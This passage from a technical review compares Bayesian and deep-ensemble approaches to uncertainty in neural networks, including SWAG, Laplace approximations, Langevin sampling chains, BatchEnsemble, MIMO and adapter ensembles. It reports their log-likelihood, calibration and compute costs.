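| CIFAR-10, larger network | Plain | −0.215 | −0.161 | −0.134 | −0.125 | −0.120 |
| | SWAG | −0.146 | −0.136 | −0.130 | −0.128 | −0.127 |
| | Laplace | −0.187 | −0.153 | −0.136 | −0.130 | −0.127 |
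| CIFAR-100 | Plain | −1.022 | −0.885 | −0.799 | −0.770 | −0.755 |
| | SWAG | −0.960 | −0.863 | −0.802 | −0.782 | −0.772 |
| | Laplace | −0.997 | −0.884 | −0.813 | −0.792 | −0.779 |
| SST-2 | Plain | −0.412 | −0.397 | −0.393 | −0.389 | −0.388 |
| | SWAG | −0.401 | −0.398 | −0.397 | −0.396 | −0.397 |
| | Laplace | −0.412 | −0.397 | −0.393 | −0.389 | −0.388 |

A single network gained a lot from SWAG. On CIFAR-10, one large network with SWAG beat two plain ones. With ten networks (K = 10), the plain ensemble was ahead of SWAG on all the image tasks, and on SST-2 it was already ahead at K = 2. Laplace did not change the log-likelihood on SST-2 at any size. Jordahn and colleagues also ranked five methods on every dataset, including a regression task. Plain networks came last at K = 1, with an average rank of 4.6, and first at K = 20, with 2.2.

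The differences at K = 20 are small, and the reported standard errors understate their uncertainty because the 30 combinations are far from independent. Two random sets of 20 networks from a pool of 30 share about 13 members on average. The same pattern on several datasets is better evidence than any one difference.

Ensembles of MC dropout networks were one exception, beating plain ensembles on SST-2 at every size, with −0.381 against −0.388 at K = 20. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the tuned dropout rates regularised the networks better, since dropout changes the training itself. Using only the SWAG averages, without any spread, also did better than SWAG in several cases. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, an ensemble of 20 averaged networks scored −0.134, better than both the plain ensemble and SWAG. Part of MultiSWAG's gain over a plain ensemble may therefore come from better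 centres. With the larger network, however, SWAG did slightly better than the averages alone, and both did worse than the plain ensemble.

### Why the plain ensemble overtakes

A short calculation shows how a method can win with few members and lose with many. Suppose the members' probabilities for the true class vary around a mean μ with variance v. The average of K independent members has variance v/K. Expanding the logarithm to second order around μ gives an expected loss of

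$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \bar{p}\right] \approx -\log\mu + \frac{v}{2\mu^2 K}$$

The average test loss of an ensemble with K members has the form a + b/K, where a is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble and b is the part of a single member's loss that adding members can remove. On CIFAR-100, fitting this formula to the results for K = 1 and K = 20 gives 0.741 + 0.281/K for the plain ensemble and 0.762 + 0.198/K for SWAG. At K = 5 these formulas predict losses of 0.797 and 0.802, and the measured losses were 0.799 and 0.802. The two curves cross near K = 4. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation puts the crossing between 7 and 8 members for both networks.

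SWAG thus does some of the averaging within each member that other members would otherwise do, which lowers b. But it also raises a, and adding more members cannot offset that increase.

The higher limit seems to come from confidence rather than accuracy. At K = 20 on CIFAR-100, the plain ensemble was 79.2% accurate, SWAG 79.4% and Laplace 79.2%. Calibration was very different:

| Method on CIFAR-100 | ECE, K = 1 | ECE, K = 20 |
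|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| SWAG | 0.020 | 0.079 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| Laplace with flow | 0.013 | 0.103 |

The method with the best calibrated single models produced the worst calibrated ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each model's prior variance or learning rate using that model's validation log-likelihood, and they note that averaging calibrated members tends to make an ensemble underconfident. The plain ensemble's ECE is consistent with this, although ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It fell to 0.019 with two members and then rose as more were added, as it would if averaging first corrected the members' overconfidence and then made the ensemble underconfident.

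If that is right, fitting a single temperature to the final average might close much of the gap or even reverse the ranking. Because the comparison uses unscaled probabilities, it shows only that individually tuned posteriors combine badly, not that local posteriors have nothing to add.

A side experiment also suggests that the tuned widths are partly calibration settings. For one CIFAR-10 network, Jordahn and colleagues tuned the Laplace prior for prediction by sampling. The log-likelihood fell from −0.208 to −0.358 when they kept that prior but replaced sampling with the approximate formula. Tuning the prior for the formula raised it to −0.201. The best width therefore depends on how the user computes the prediction, although the posterior itself does not.

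### Draws, mixing weights and covariance scale

Jordahn and colleagues checked several other explanations. The log-likelihood had stopped improving by 200 draws for every method and dataset, so the Bayesian ensembles were probably not handicapped by having only about ten draws for each of their 20 members. Drawing equally from each member, instead of choosing members at random, helped slightly in nearly every case.

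Equal mixing weights were not the problem either. The researchers chose the weights by stacking, which maximises the validation log-likelihood of the combined prediction, and got almost equal ones. The entropy of the weights was 0.99997 of its maximum on CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 on CIFAR-100. In an ensemble of 20, the CIFAR-10 figure means a typical weight differs from 1/20 by little more than 1%. This supports equal weights for prediction when all the members come from one training recipe. It does not show that the modes hold equal posterior mass, which stacking does not measure.

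The scale of the covariance did matter. Jordahn and colleagues multiplied every covariance by the same λ, from 1 down to 0.001, for SWAG and Laplace on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The full width (λ = 1) was worse than a smaller one in every case except SWAG with five members on CIFAR-10. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, some intermediate widths beat both the full-width mixture and the plain ensemble, especially with five or ten members. These are test results, so a user would have to choose λ on validation data and might gain less. They still suggest that some spread around each solution can help if its size suits the whole ensemble.

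Jordahn and colleagues list other possible causes, including a poor prior, the crude shape of the Gaussians, last-layer methods ignoring uncertainty in the other layers, and a lack of reparameterisation invariance, which means that two settings of the weights can compute the same function but get local Gaussians that imply different predictions. Their flow experiment counts against the Gaussian shape as the main cause, at least in the last layer. On CIFAR-100, the flow improved the calibration of single models and hardly changed their log-likelihood, but at K = 20 its log-likelihood was −0.805, compared with −0.779 for the Gaussian it started from. Longer flows with 30 transformations did even worse, at −0.820.

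The only advantage the mixtures kept in large ensembles was slightly better detection of unfamiliar inputs, measured by AUROC. The unfamiliar images were house numbers and the other CIFAR dataset, and the unfamiliar text was financial news. The best approximation varied with the dataset and network. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the local posteriors must do more than lower confidence everywhere. With ten or more members, however, the mixtures had a worse log-likelihood on familiar data.

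### Running a Markov chain from each member

Sampling can replace the fitted Gaussian. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) start a Markov chain at every member and average over all the draws. Their method, MILE, follows earlier work that did the same with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that sets its own trajectory lengths. NUTS would have needed weeks for the larger networks in their study.

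MILE moves a particle through weight space at constant speed, and only its direction u changes:

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = \left(I - uu^\top\right)\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\, dB\right)$$

Here d is the number of weights, dB is Gaussian noise and η sets its strength. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of each push that points along the motion, so the push turns the particle without speeding it up. For example, if a particle with two weights moves in direction (1, 0) and the scaled gradient is (3, 1), only (0, 1) remains at first. After 0.1 units of time with the same gradient and no noise, the direction is about (0.996, 0.086). With very small steps, the chain's long-run distribution is the posterior for any value of η. Changing η only changes how quickly the noise randomizes the particle's direction.

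The full procedure has four stages:

1. Train K networks independently, with weight decay and early stopping. This produces an ordinary deep ensemble.
2. Start a chain from each network and run 40,000 warm-up steps. As in HMC, changes in energy measure the numerical error. The software adjusts the step size to keep this error near a target, which it lowers gradually.
3. Run another 10,000 steps to estimate how far the particle should travel before it loses its direction.
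4. Run 10,000 sampling steps and keep every 10th or 100th setting of the weights. Average the predictions of all the retained draws from all K chains.

The chain needs a long warm-up because it starts at the trained network, near the peak of the posterior, and has to move outwards before its draws are representative. With a standard Gaussian posterior over 850 weights, a typical draw lies about √850 ≈ 29 standard deviations from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre.

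The original sampler also needed changes to run reliably on neural networks. On four regression datasets, 78% to 86% of its chains broke down numerically, even when they started from trained networks. No chains broke down with MILE's smaller initial steps and other adjustments.

MILE runs short chains without the accept-or-reject step. Sommer and colleagues accept the resulting bias in exchange for speed. Their check for mixing within chains, a variant of R-hat, stayed well above the usual threshold of 1.1. MILE also weights every chain equally, so its results depend on where training ends, as an ensemble's do. Its samples represent the posterior around each member more accurately than a fitted Gaussian can, but they are not exact draws from the whole posterior.

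The table compares test log-likelihoods in classification. The entries for "one network" and "one chain" are averages over the ensemble members and the chains, respectively. The ensembles had 12 members on the tabular data (Ionosphere and Income), 10 on the image data, 8 for the first two IMDB networks and 4 for the third.

| Data | Weights | One network | One chain | Ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
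| Ionosphere | 850 | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 |
| Income | 2,386 | −0.334 | −0.315 | −0.318 | −0.313 |
| MNIST | 7,452 | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST, smaller | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| IMDB, first network | 68,448 | −0.550 | −0.546 | −0.544 | −0.544 |
| IMDB, second network | 55,778 | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 |
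| IMDB, third network | 106,190 | −0.509 | −0.493 | −0.507 | −0.491 |

MILE matched or beat the plain ensemble every time, but the source of the gain varied. On Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, one chain did far better than an ensemble of 12 networks, and the other 11 chains added almost nothing. On the smaller Fashion-MNIST network, most of the gain came from the separate training runs. On the larger one, a single chain gave an improvement of 0.136, an ensemble of ten gave 0.134, and using both gave only 0.145, so averaging within modes and averaging between them apparently corrected mostly the same errors.

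Adding members to the plain ensemble would probably not have brought it level with the single chain on Ionosphere. The a + b/K rule puts the ensemble's limit at about −0.300, compared with −0.168 for the single chain. However, the dataset has only 351 records, with about 70 used for testing, so three confident mistakes could produce a gap of this size. A NUTS-based ensemble reached −0.172 on the same task, so the result at least does not depend on MILE's particular dynamics.

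On the larger Fashion-MNIST network, however, the same rule puts the limit of the plain ensemble at about −0.212, slightly better than MILE's −0.216, so a few dozen plain members might have matched MILE's ten chains.

### Chains with mini-batches

Every MILE step uses the gradient over the full training set, which limits the method to small problems. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this gradient with one from a small batch and drops the added noise, because the small-batch gradient is already noisy.

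This works in theory if the batch noise is equally strong in every direction, but in real networks it is not, and the chain drifts towards the wrong distribution. On an artificial ten-dimensional Gaussian, a normalised squared error in the draws' variance rose from 0.003 with equal noise to 0.245 with unequal noise. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced the error to 0.038.

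Larger networks also suffered from numerical instability. The software therefore tracks recent energy errors and undoes any step whose error exceeds the 98th percentile of a distribution fitted to them. Without this safeguard, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance level.

With both corrections, eight chains on that ResNet-18 reached a log-likelihood of −0.26, against −0.30 for the eight plain networks. A single network scored −0.439 and a single chain −0.355. Cyclical SGLD, an older sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, performed about as well as the new method, scoring −0.258 when it also ran from eight members. The improvement therefore seems to come from running chains around the members and to depend little on which good sampler is used.

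A small language model that predicts the next character of a Shakespeare text showed a similar pattern. Its perplexity was 5.04 for one network, 4.78 for one chain, 4.45 for four networks and 4.30 for four chains. Separate training runs reduced perplexity more than sampling did, but adding sampling reduced it further.

### Why the results differ

Jordahn and colleagues found that local posteriors hurt large ensembles, while the sampling papers found that they help. The most obvious difference is the accuracy of the starting networks. The individual ResNet-18 networks in the 2026 sampling study were 85.4% accurate on CIFAR-10. Jordahn and colleagues' plain networks were 93.8% and 94.7% accurate, and were trained with random flips and crops, which the sampling study probably left out.

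A chain has more room to improve a weak starting network. One chain raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 from 85.4% to 88.6%, whereas SWAG raised the smaller CIFAR-10 network of Jordahn and colleagues only from 93.8% to 94.1%. Some of the chain's gain may come from further training. The ResNet-18 study also reports an accuracy of 89.2% for a Laplace approximation. A Gaussian centred on a network rarely raises accuracy by almost four points, so the separate 300-epoch run behind it had probably produced a better network. An ensemble of one late draw per chain could separate the effect of further training from that of averaging within each mode. If it matched the full set of draws, most of the gain would have come from the chains finding better weights.

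Regularisation also differed within the sampling studies. The MILE baseline was trained on the negative log-likelihood with weight decay and early stopping, while the chains sampled a posterior with a Gaussian prior. For the larger image and text networks, Sommer and colleagues set the prior variance between 0.1 and 0.4 instead of the default of 1, because a poorly chosen variance can hurt performance. The baseline members are therefore not MAP solutions of the posterior the chains sampled, and the comparison changes the regularisation as well as the averaging. The MC dropout result on SST-2 shows that regularisation alone might be enough to make a Bayesian ensemble perform better.

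The amount of data probably matters as well. MILE's gain over the ensemble was 0.142 on Ionosphere, with about 250 training records, and 0.005 on Income, with more than 30,000. With few records, many directions in weight space are almost unconstrained, so there is more to average over around each solution. Kobialka and colleagues looked for such directions in networks with one hidden layer by testing whether weight could be shifted within groups of similar units without changing the output. They found this redundancy in nearly every posterior draw, and more of it in larger networks. A chain can follow these directions through the whole network, while a last-layer Gaussian is limited to the last layer and SWAG covers only the directions in which the weights moved during training.

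Sampling around a member helps when it varies the weights in directions that the training data leave undetermined but that affect predictions on the test data. Redundancy alone doesn't guarantee better predictions. This may be why network size alone is a poor predictor of the gain in the MILE results. The gain was 0.081 for an IMDB network with 55,778 weights, zero for one with 68,448 and 0.016 for one with 106,190. The last two also differed from the first in how many of their weights the chains sampled, because the first learned its word embeddings and the others used fixed, pretrained ones.

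The two lines of work also set the width of each local posterior differently. Jordahn and colleagues chose it so that each model predicted well by itself, which can make the average of 20 models underconfident. In MILE, the prior and the data determine the width, and nobody tunes it to calibrate a single chain. Sampling may therefore combine better with ensembling for reasons that have little to do with the shape of the distribution.

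A fair test would run chains from well-trained networks, extend the ensembles to 20 or more members, and fit one temperature to each final average. It would also have to deal with data augmentation. Jordahn and colleagues trained their networks with augmentation but fitted the Laplace approximations without it, because including it made the results worse. Each Gaussian was therefore centred at a minimum of one loss but used the curvature of another. A sampler started from the same networks would have a similar mismatch, and could drift away from the accurate solutions that augmentation had produced.

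## What each method costs in training, memory and prediction

Running chains from 20 well-trained networks would take 20 training runs before the first chain could start, and each saved draw would require storing another copy of the network. Few users have the compute and storage for this. Because training happens once but prediction is repeated for every input, a method that takes little compute to train can still use more in the long run.

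### Training runs, stored numbers and forward passes

In the table, P is the number of weights in one network, M the number of ensemble members and S the number of draws averaged for each prediction. R is the number of snapshots in SWAG's low-rank matrix. Training compute is measured in ordinary training runs, and one Markov chain takes as much compute as c of them.

| Method | Training runs | Stored numbers | Forward passes per prediction |
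|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | P | 1 |
| Ensemble of M | M | MP | M |
| Mean-field variational inference | about 1 | 2P | S |
| MC dropout | about 1 | P | S |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus one pass through the data | P plus the last layer's covariance | 1 |
| SWAG | 1, plus at least R passes through the data | (R + 2)P | S |
| Chains from M members | M(1 + c) | SP | S |

The mean-field entry assumes one draw per training step and an optimiser such as IVON, whose steps take about as long as Adam's. Dropout networks can need longer training. Ashukha and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR for 400 epochs with dropout and 300 without. Last-layer Laplace needs only one forward pass because the earlier layers are fixed, and sampling the last layer adds little computation. The table leaves out the memory used by gradients and optimiser state during training.

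Our worked example is a ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, 2,048 features before the output layer and 1,000 classes. We assume M = 5, S = 20 and R = 20, with four bytes per number and 100 passes through the data per training run. We also assume that each of the five chains takes as much computation as a training run (c = 1) and supplies four draws, and that the Laplace covariance is Kronecker-factored.

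| Method | Training runs | Stored numbers | Storage | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 25 million | 0.10 GB | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 125 million | 0.50 GB | 5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 1 | 50 million | 0.20 GB | 20 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 25 million | 0.10 GB | 20 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.01 | 30 million | 0.12 GB | 1 |
| SWAG | 1.2 | 550 million | 2.2 GB | 20 |
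| Chains from five members | 10 | 500 million | 2.0 GB | 20 |

The ensemble takes five times as much computation to train as MC dropout but a quarter as much per prediction, with 5 forward passes instead of 20. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so training for 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images equals about 384 million forward passes. The ensemble's four extra training runs add about 1.5 billion passes, but it saves 15 with every prediction, so it uses less computation overall after about 100 million predictions. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate the ensemble's average, can reduce prediction to a single pass but requires another training run.

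The Laplace figure depends heavily on the form of the covariance. With 1,000 classes, the last layer has about 2 million weights, so its full covariance matrix has 4.2 trillion entries, while the two Kronecker factors have 5.2 million in total. With ten classes, the full matrix is feasible but takes 1.7 GB, more than three times as much memory as five complete networks.

SWAG's storage grows just as quickly with R. Jordahn and colleagues used R = 100 for most of their networks and R = 25 for the larger CIFAR-10 network. At R = 100, the ResNet-50 would need 10 GB. A user who is satisfied with 20 fixed draws can store those instead, which also avoids recomputing the batch normalisation statistics each time.

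With five machines, an ensemble finishes in the time of one run. A single chain cannot be split across machines because each step starts where the last one ended. Five chains can run in parallel, but each needs its own warm-up, and in the example they take as long as two runs. The assumption that c = 1 also favors samplers such as MILE and HMC, which use the full training set at every step.

### How many networks a method is worth

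Averaging 20 draws costs four times as much as averaging five networks, so it matters how much each draw contributes. Ashukha and colleagues answer this with the deep ensemble equivalent. For a method m that averages k draws, it is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that predicts at least as well:

$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\bigl\{\, l \ge 1 \;:\; \text{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k) \,\bigr\}$$

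CLL is the test log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Linear interpolation gives the values between whole numbers of networks. If an ensemble of two networks scores −0.80 and an ensemble of three scores −0.77, a method that scores −0.785 counts as equivalent to 2.5 networks.

The table gives the researchers' results from 2020. The CIFAR column shows the range over four architectures and two datasets, although they ran dropout with only two of the architectures. A snapshot ensemble comes from one long training run in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, with one network saved at the end of each cycle.

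| Method | CIFAR, 100 draws | ImageNet, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 6.2 to 100 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.1 to 28.2 | not run |
| SWAG | 2.0 to 6.0 | not run |
| Mean-field variational inference | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 |
| MC dropout | 1.1 to 1.5 | not run |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | at most 1.6 | 1.0 |

A hundred passes with MC dropout were thus worth less than two passes through two separate networks.

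The score depends on how well the reference networks were trained. On CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots of a wide residual network matched 100 separate networks, and Ashukha and colleagues suggest that the separate networks may have been trained too briefly. The score also doesn't account for how much training each method needs. Those 70 snapshots took 2,800 passes through the data, while the 100 networks took 30,000. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, however, 100 snapshots took 4,000 passes and matched only 6.2 separate networks, which would have taken 1,860 passes. On average, methods that collect snapshots needed between a half and a fifth as much training as an equally good ensemble, but up to 25 times as much computation to make predictions.

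Later results give similar values for the approximations that use fewer resources. Applying the a + b/K rule to the log-likelihoods of Jordahn and colleagues makes one network with SWAG equivalent to 1.3 to 3.0 plain networks, and one with last-layer Laplace equivalent to 1.0 to 1.4. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shen and colleagues, the same rule gives 1.7 networks for MC dropout, 2.1 for SWAG and 2.6 for IVON. These figures come from probabilities without temperature scaling, so they partly reflect a reduction in overconfidence that a single temperature could also have achieved.

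Thorough sampling of small networks is an exception to this pattern. By the earlier estimates, a single MILE chain performed as well as an ensemble of about ten plain networks on the larger Fashion-MNIST network, and better than an ensemble of any size on Ionosphere. In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues concluded that methods confined to one mode cannot compete with methods that explore several, and asked whether better posterior approximations would narrow the gap. Better approximations have since narrowed it on small problems.

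### Members that share weights

Ensemble members can share most of their weights. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give all members the same matrix W in each layer, and each member i two vectors of its own:

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each member rescales the rows and columns of W. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights plus 2,000 for each member, or 1.008 million in total. In a ResNet-32, a BatchEnsemble with four members was 10% larger than a single network.

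Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues go further in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) with multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks. A MIMO network with three members takes three images at once and has three output layers. During training the images are unrelated, and each output layer learns to classify a different one. Features of the other two images don't help it do so, and the network therefore splits into three nearly separate subnetworks. At prediction, the user feeds in the same image three times and averages the outputs. Only the first and last layers grow, which added 13,000 weights to a network of 36.5 million.

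Havasi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network. The half-width networks have half as many filters per layer and therefore about a quarter of the weights, so four of them are roughly as large as one full-width network.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.086 | 0.63 ms |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 81.5% | 0.740 | 0.056 | 2.55 ms |
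| MIMO, three members | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.022 | 0.64 ms |
| Four half-width networks | 81.5% | 0.694 | 0.017 | 0.82 ms |
| Four full networks | 82.7% | 0.666 | 0.021 | 2.54 ms |

MIMO performed nearly as well as the full ensemble, with the prediction time of a single network. Training it took nearly as much compute as training the ensemble, because each batch contained every example four times. BatchEnsemble saved memory but no time, since each member still has to process the image. Wen and colleagues report a threefold speed-up over separate networks, but this depends on hardware that can handle larger batches.

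The half-width networks weaken the case for both BatchEnsemble and MIMO. They need no new architecture, predicted better than BatchEnsemble with similar storage, and had an NLL within 0.004 of MIMO's.

Sharing weights can also remove the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement between members by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting house numbers.

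| Method | NLL | Disagreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.237 | none | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.924 |

In a smaller test on MNIST, the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and almost never predicted different classes.

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results mainly to scale, because Wen and colleagues trained larger networks for longer. Havasi and colleagues' results partly support this. BatchEnsemble achieved 8% of the full ensemble's NLL reduction in the ResNet-18 experiment, compared with 36% for the wide network on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it achieved none. All four figures fit Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the members differ more when the network is large relative to the data. MIMO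 has the same limitation. A ResNet-50 has too little spare capacity for two independent ImageNet classifiers, so Havasi and colleagues gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time. The NLL was then 0.887, compared with 0.943 for one network and 0.877 for an ensemble of four.

BatchEnsemble has done better outside image classification. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series with far fewer parameters. One regression test on Californian house prices held back extreme inputs for testing. Epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 with BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 with a deep ensemble. The BatchEnsemble members disagreed on the unfamiliar inputs, but less than a fifth as much as the deep ensemble's.

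### One larger network

The compute needed for several networks could instead go to a single larger one, which Abe and colleagues argue gives the same benefits. They compared four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10, and both had a Brier score of 0.084, summed over classes rather than averaged. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built in the same way, both scored 0.210. Averaging and widening also tended to help on the same images. Their per-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one, about as high as between two ensembles of equal quality.

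Abe and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagree more on shifted images because each network becomes less certain by itself. Researchers often take this extra disagreement as a sign that the ensemble detects the shift, but it nearly disappeared in a comparison of familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were, on average, equally uncertain. In a further test, the predictions of exact Bayesian inference varied more on shifted data even after a similar adjustment. Abe and colleagues conclude that users should not treat ensemble members as true posterior draws.

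A comparison of robustness used 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on ordinary test images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. Their lead over single networks on shifted images was therefore as large as their higher accuracy on ordinary images would suggest. The same pattern held for NLL and the Brier score.

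These experiments compare networks that perform equally well, but don't establish how much training, memory or computation a single network needs to match an ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that a single network as good as an ensemble is not always easy to train, and that ensembling is still a reliable way to improve a model. Ensembles do better at a fixed total size, at least on CIFAR-100, where the four half-width networks above had an NLL of 0.694 and one full-width network of about the same total size had 0.875.

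Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equal calibration. Havasi and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with twice the usual number of filters with four ordinary ones on ImageNet:

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide network | 77.9% | 0.938 | 0.072 | 45.0% | 0.150 |
| Four ordinary networks | 77.5% | 0.877 | 0.031 | 42.1% | 0.051 |

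The wide network was slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. Temperature scaling might close the gap on clean images, but it usually corrects less of the calibration error on corrupted ones. The ensemble in this comparison may have been weak, since an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks reached 78.8% in the study by Ashukha and colleagues. Ovadia and colleagues had also found that doubling the number of filters in a single network gave none of the ensemble's benefit under distribution shift.

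The argument is also limited because all the shifted images belonged to known classes. It does not establish whether a larger network would also match an ensemble at detecting unknown classes. Abe and colleagues make a good case that, under mild shift, disagreement among ensemble members provides little information that a better single network would lack, but they do not show that such a network needs fewer computing resources.

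### Fine-tuning one pretrained model

Many classifiers now start from a large model that someone else has pretrained on general data. A deep ensemble as originally defined would repeat that pretraining for every member. Jordahn and colleagues trained their text networks from scratch because pretraining them would have taken too much compute. In practice, the members start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in how fine-tuning changes them.

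Low-rank adapters make this fine-tuning much cheaper to store. The user freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains only a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

The table compares the ways to average over adapters in an example language model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width d of 4,096. In each layer, two matrices each have an adapter of rank r = 8. Each adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, so the 64 adapters have 4.2 million in total.

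| Method | Stored numbers beyond the pretrained model | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| One set of adapters | 4.2 million | 1 |
| Five sets of adapters | 21 million | 5 |
| Mean-field inference on the adapters | 8.4 million | S |
| Laplace with a diagonal covariance | 8.4 million | S, or 1 with linearisation |
| Laplace with full Kronecker factors | 2.2 billion | S, or 1 with linearisation |
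| Five fully fine-tuned models | 35 billion | 5 |

Adapters remove almost all of the extra storage an ensemble needs, but not the extra computation at prediction. The first adapter changes the input to every later layer, so each member needs its own pass through all 7 billion weights. With S = 20, a variational method needs four times as many passes at prediction as five sets of adapters, but only one fine-tuning run.

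Linearised Laplace avoids repeated passes, but it requires the derivatives of every logit with respect to the adapter weights. Computing them takes one backward pass per class, which is manageable for two classes but slow for 1,000. Kronecker factors also save less memory here than they seem to. For an 8 × 4,096 matrix, one factor is 8 × 8 and the other is 4,096 × 4,096, which is 512 times as large as the matrix itself. A practical version has to compress the large factors.

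The variational method of Toure and Stephens, described earlier, places its Gaussians on a product of the same form. On film reviews, its NLL was worse than that of a single ordinary network, whereas an ensemble improved on the single network. These results are at most a rough guide to adapters, because the networks had no pretrained weights to correct.

Whether an ensemble of adapters is worth its extra passes depends on how much the members differ. Training usually starts with B = 0 and a random A, so every member begins with the same pretrained features. The first step then changes only B. If a training example gives a layer the input h, its effect on the output for another input h′ is proportional to

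$$h^\top A^\top A\, h'$$

With suitable scaling, this equals hᵀh′ on average, which is what full fine-tuning of W would give. For h′ = h and r = 8, its standard deviation across members is √(2/8), or 50%, of the mean. If all 64 adapters contribute equally and independently, the standard deviation of the total is 50%/√64, or about 6%, of its mean. Members therefore start by learning almost the same function despite having unrelated adapter weights. Later training steps can increase the differences, as can a new, randomly initialized output layer.

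Evidence from other kinds of weight sharing is mixed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites a 2025 result by Kirsch that implicit weight sharing in large models can make nominally independent members behave like far fewer models. Havasi and colleagues found that three output layers on one shared network made nearly identical predictions, with an NLL of 0.834 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.690 for MIMO. However, the ensembles of Seligmann and colleagues, whose members also shared pretrained weights, helped a great deal on photographs, though not on text. Training could change every weight in those members, but adapters allow much smaller changes, so members that differ only in their adapters could well be more alike.

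Klein tested repulsive last-layer ensembles, which put several output layers on one shared network and add a training term that rewards different predictions. They need only one pass through the shared layers and made predictions faster than any other approach in the study. The added disagreement may not be useful, though, since rewarding diversity made many ensembles of large networks worse in earlier experiments.

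A user can test whether an ensemble of adapters helps, with little compute, by fine-tuning two sets and comparing the log-likelihood of their averaged predictions on validation data with the mean of their separate log-likelihoods. Under the a + b/K rule, adding the second member gives half the improvement that an unlimited number would. If the two together gain almost nothing, three more would add computation to each prediction for little further improvement.
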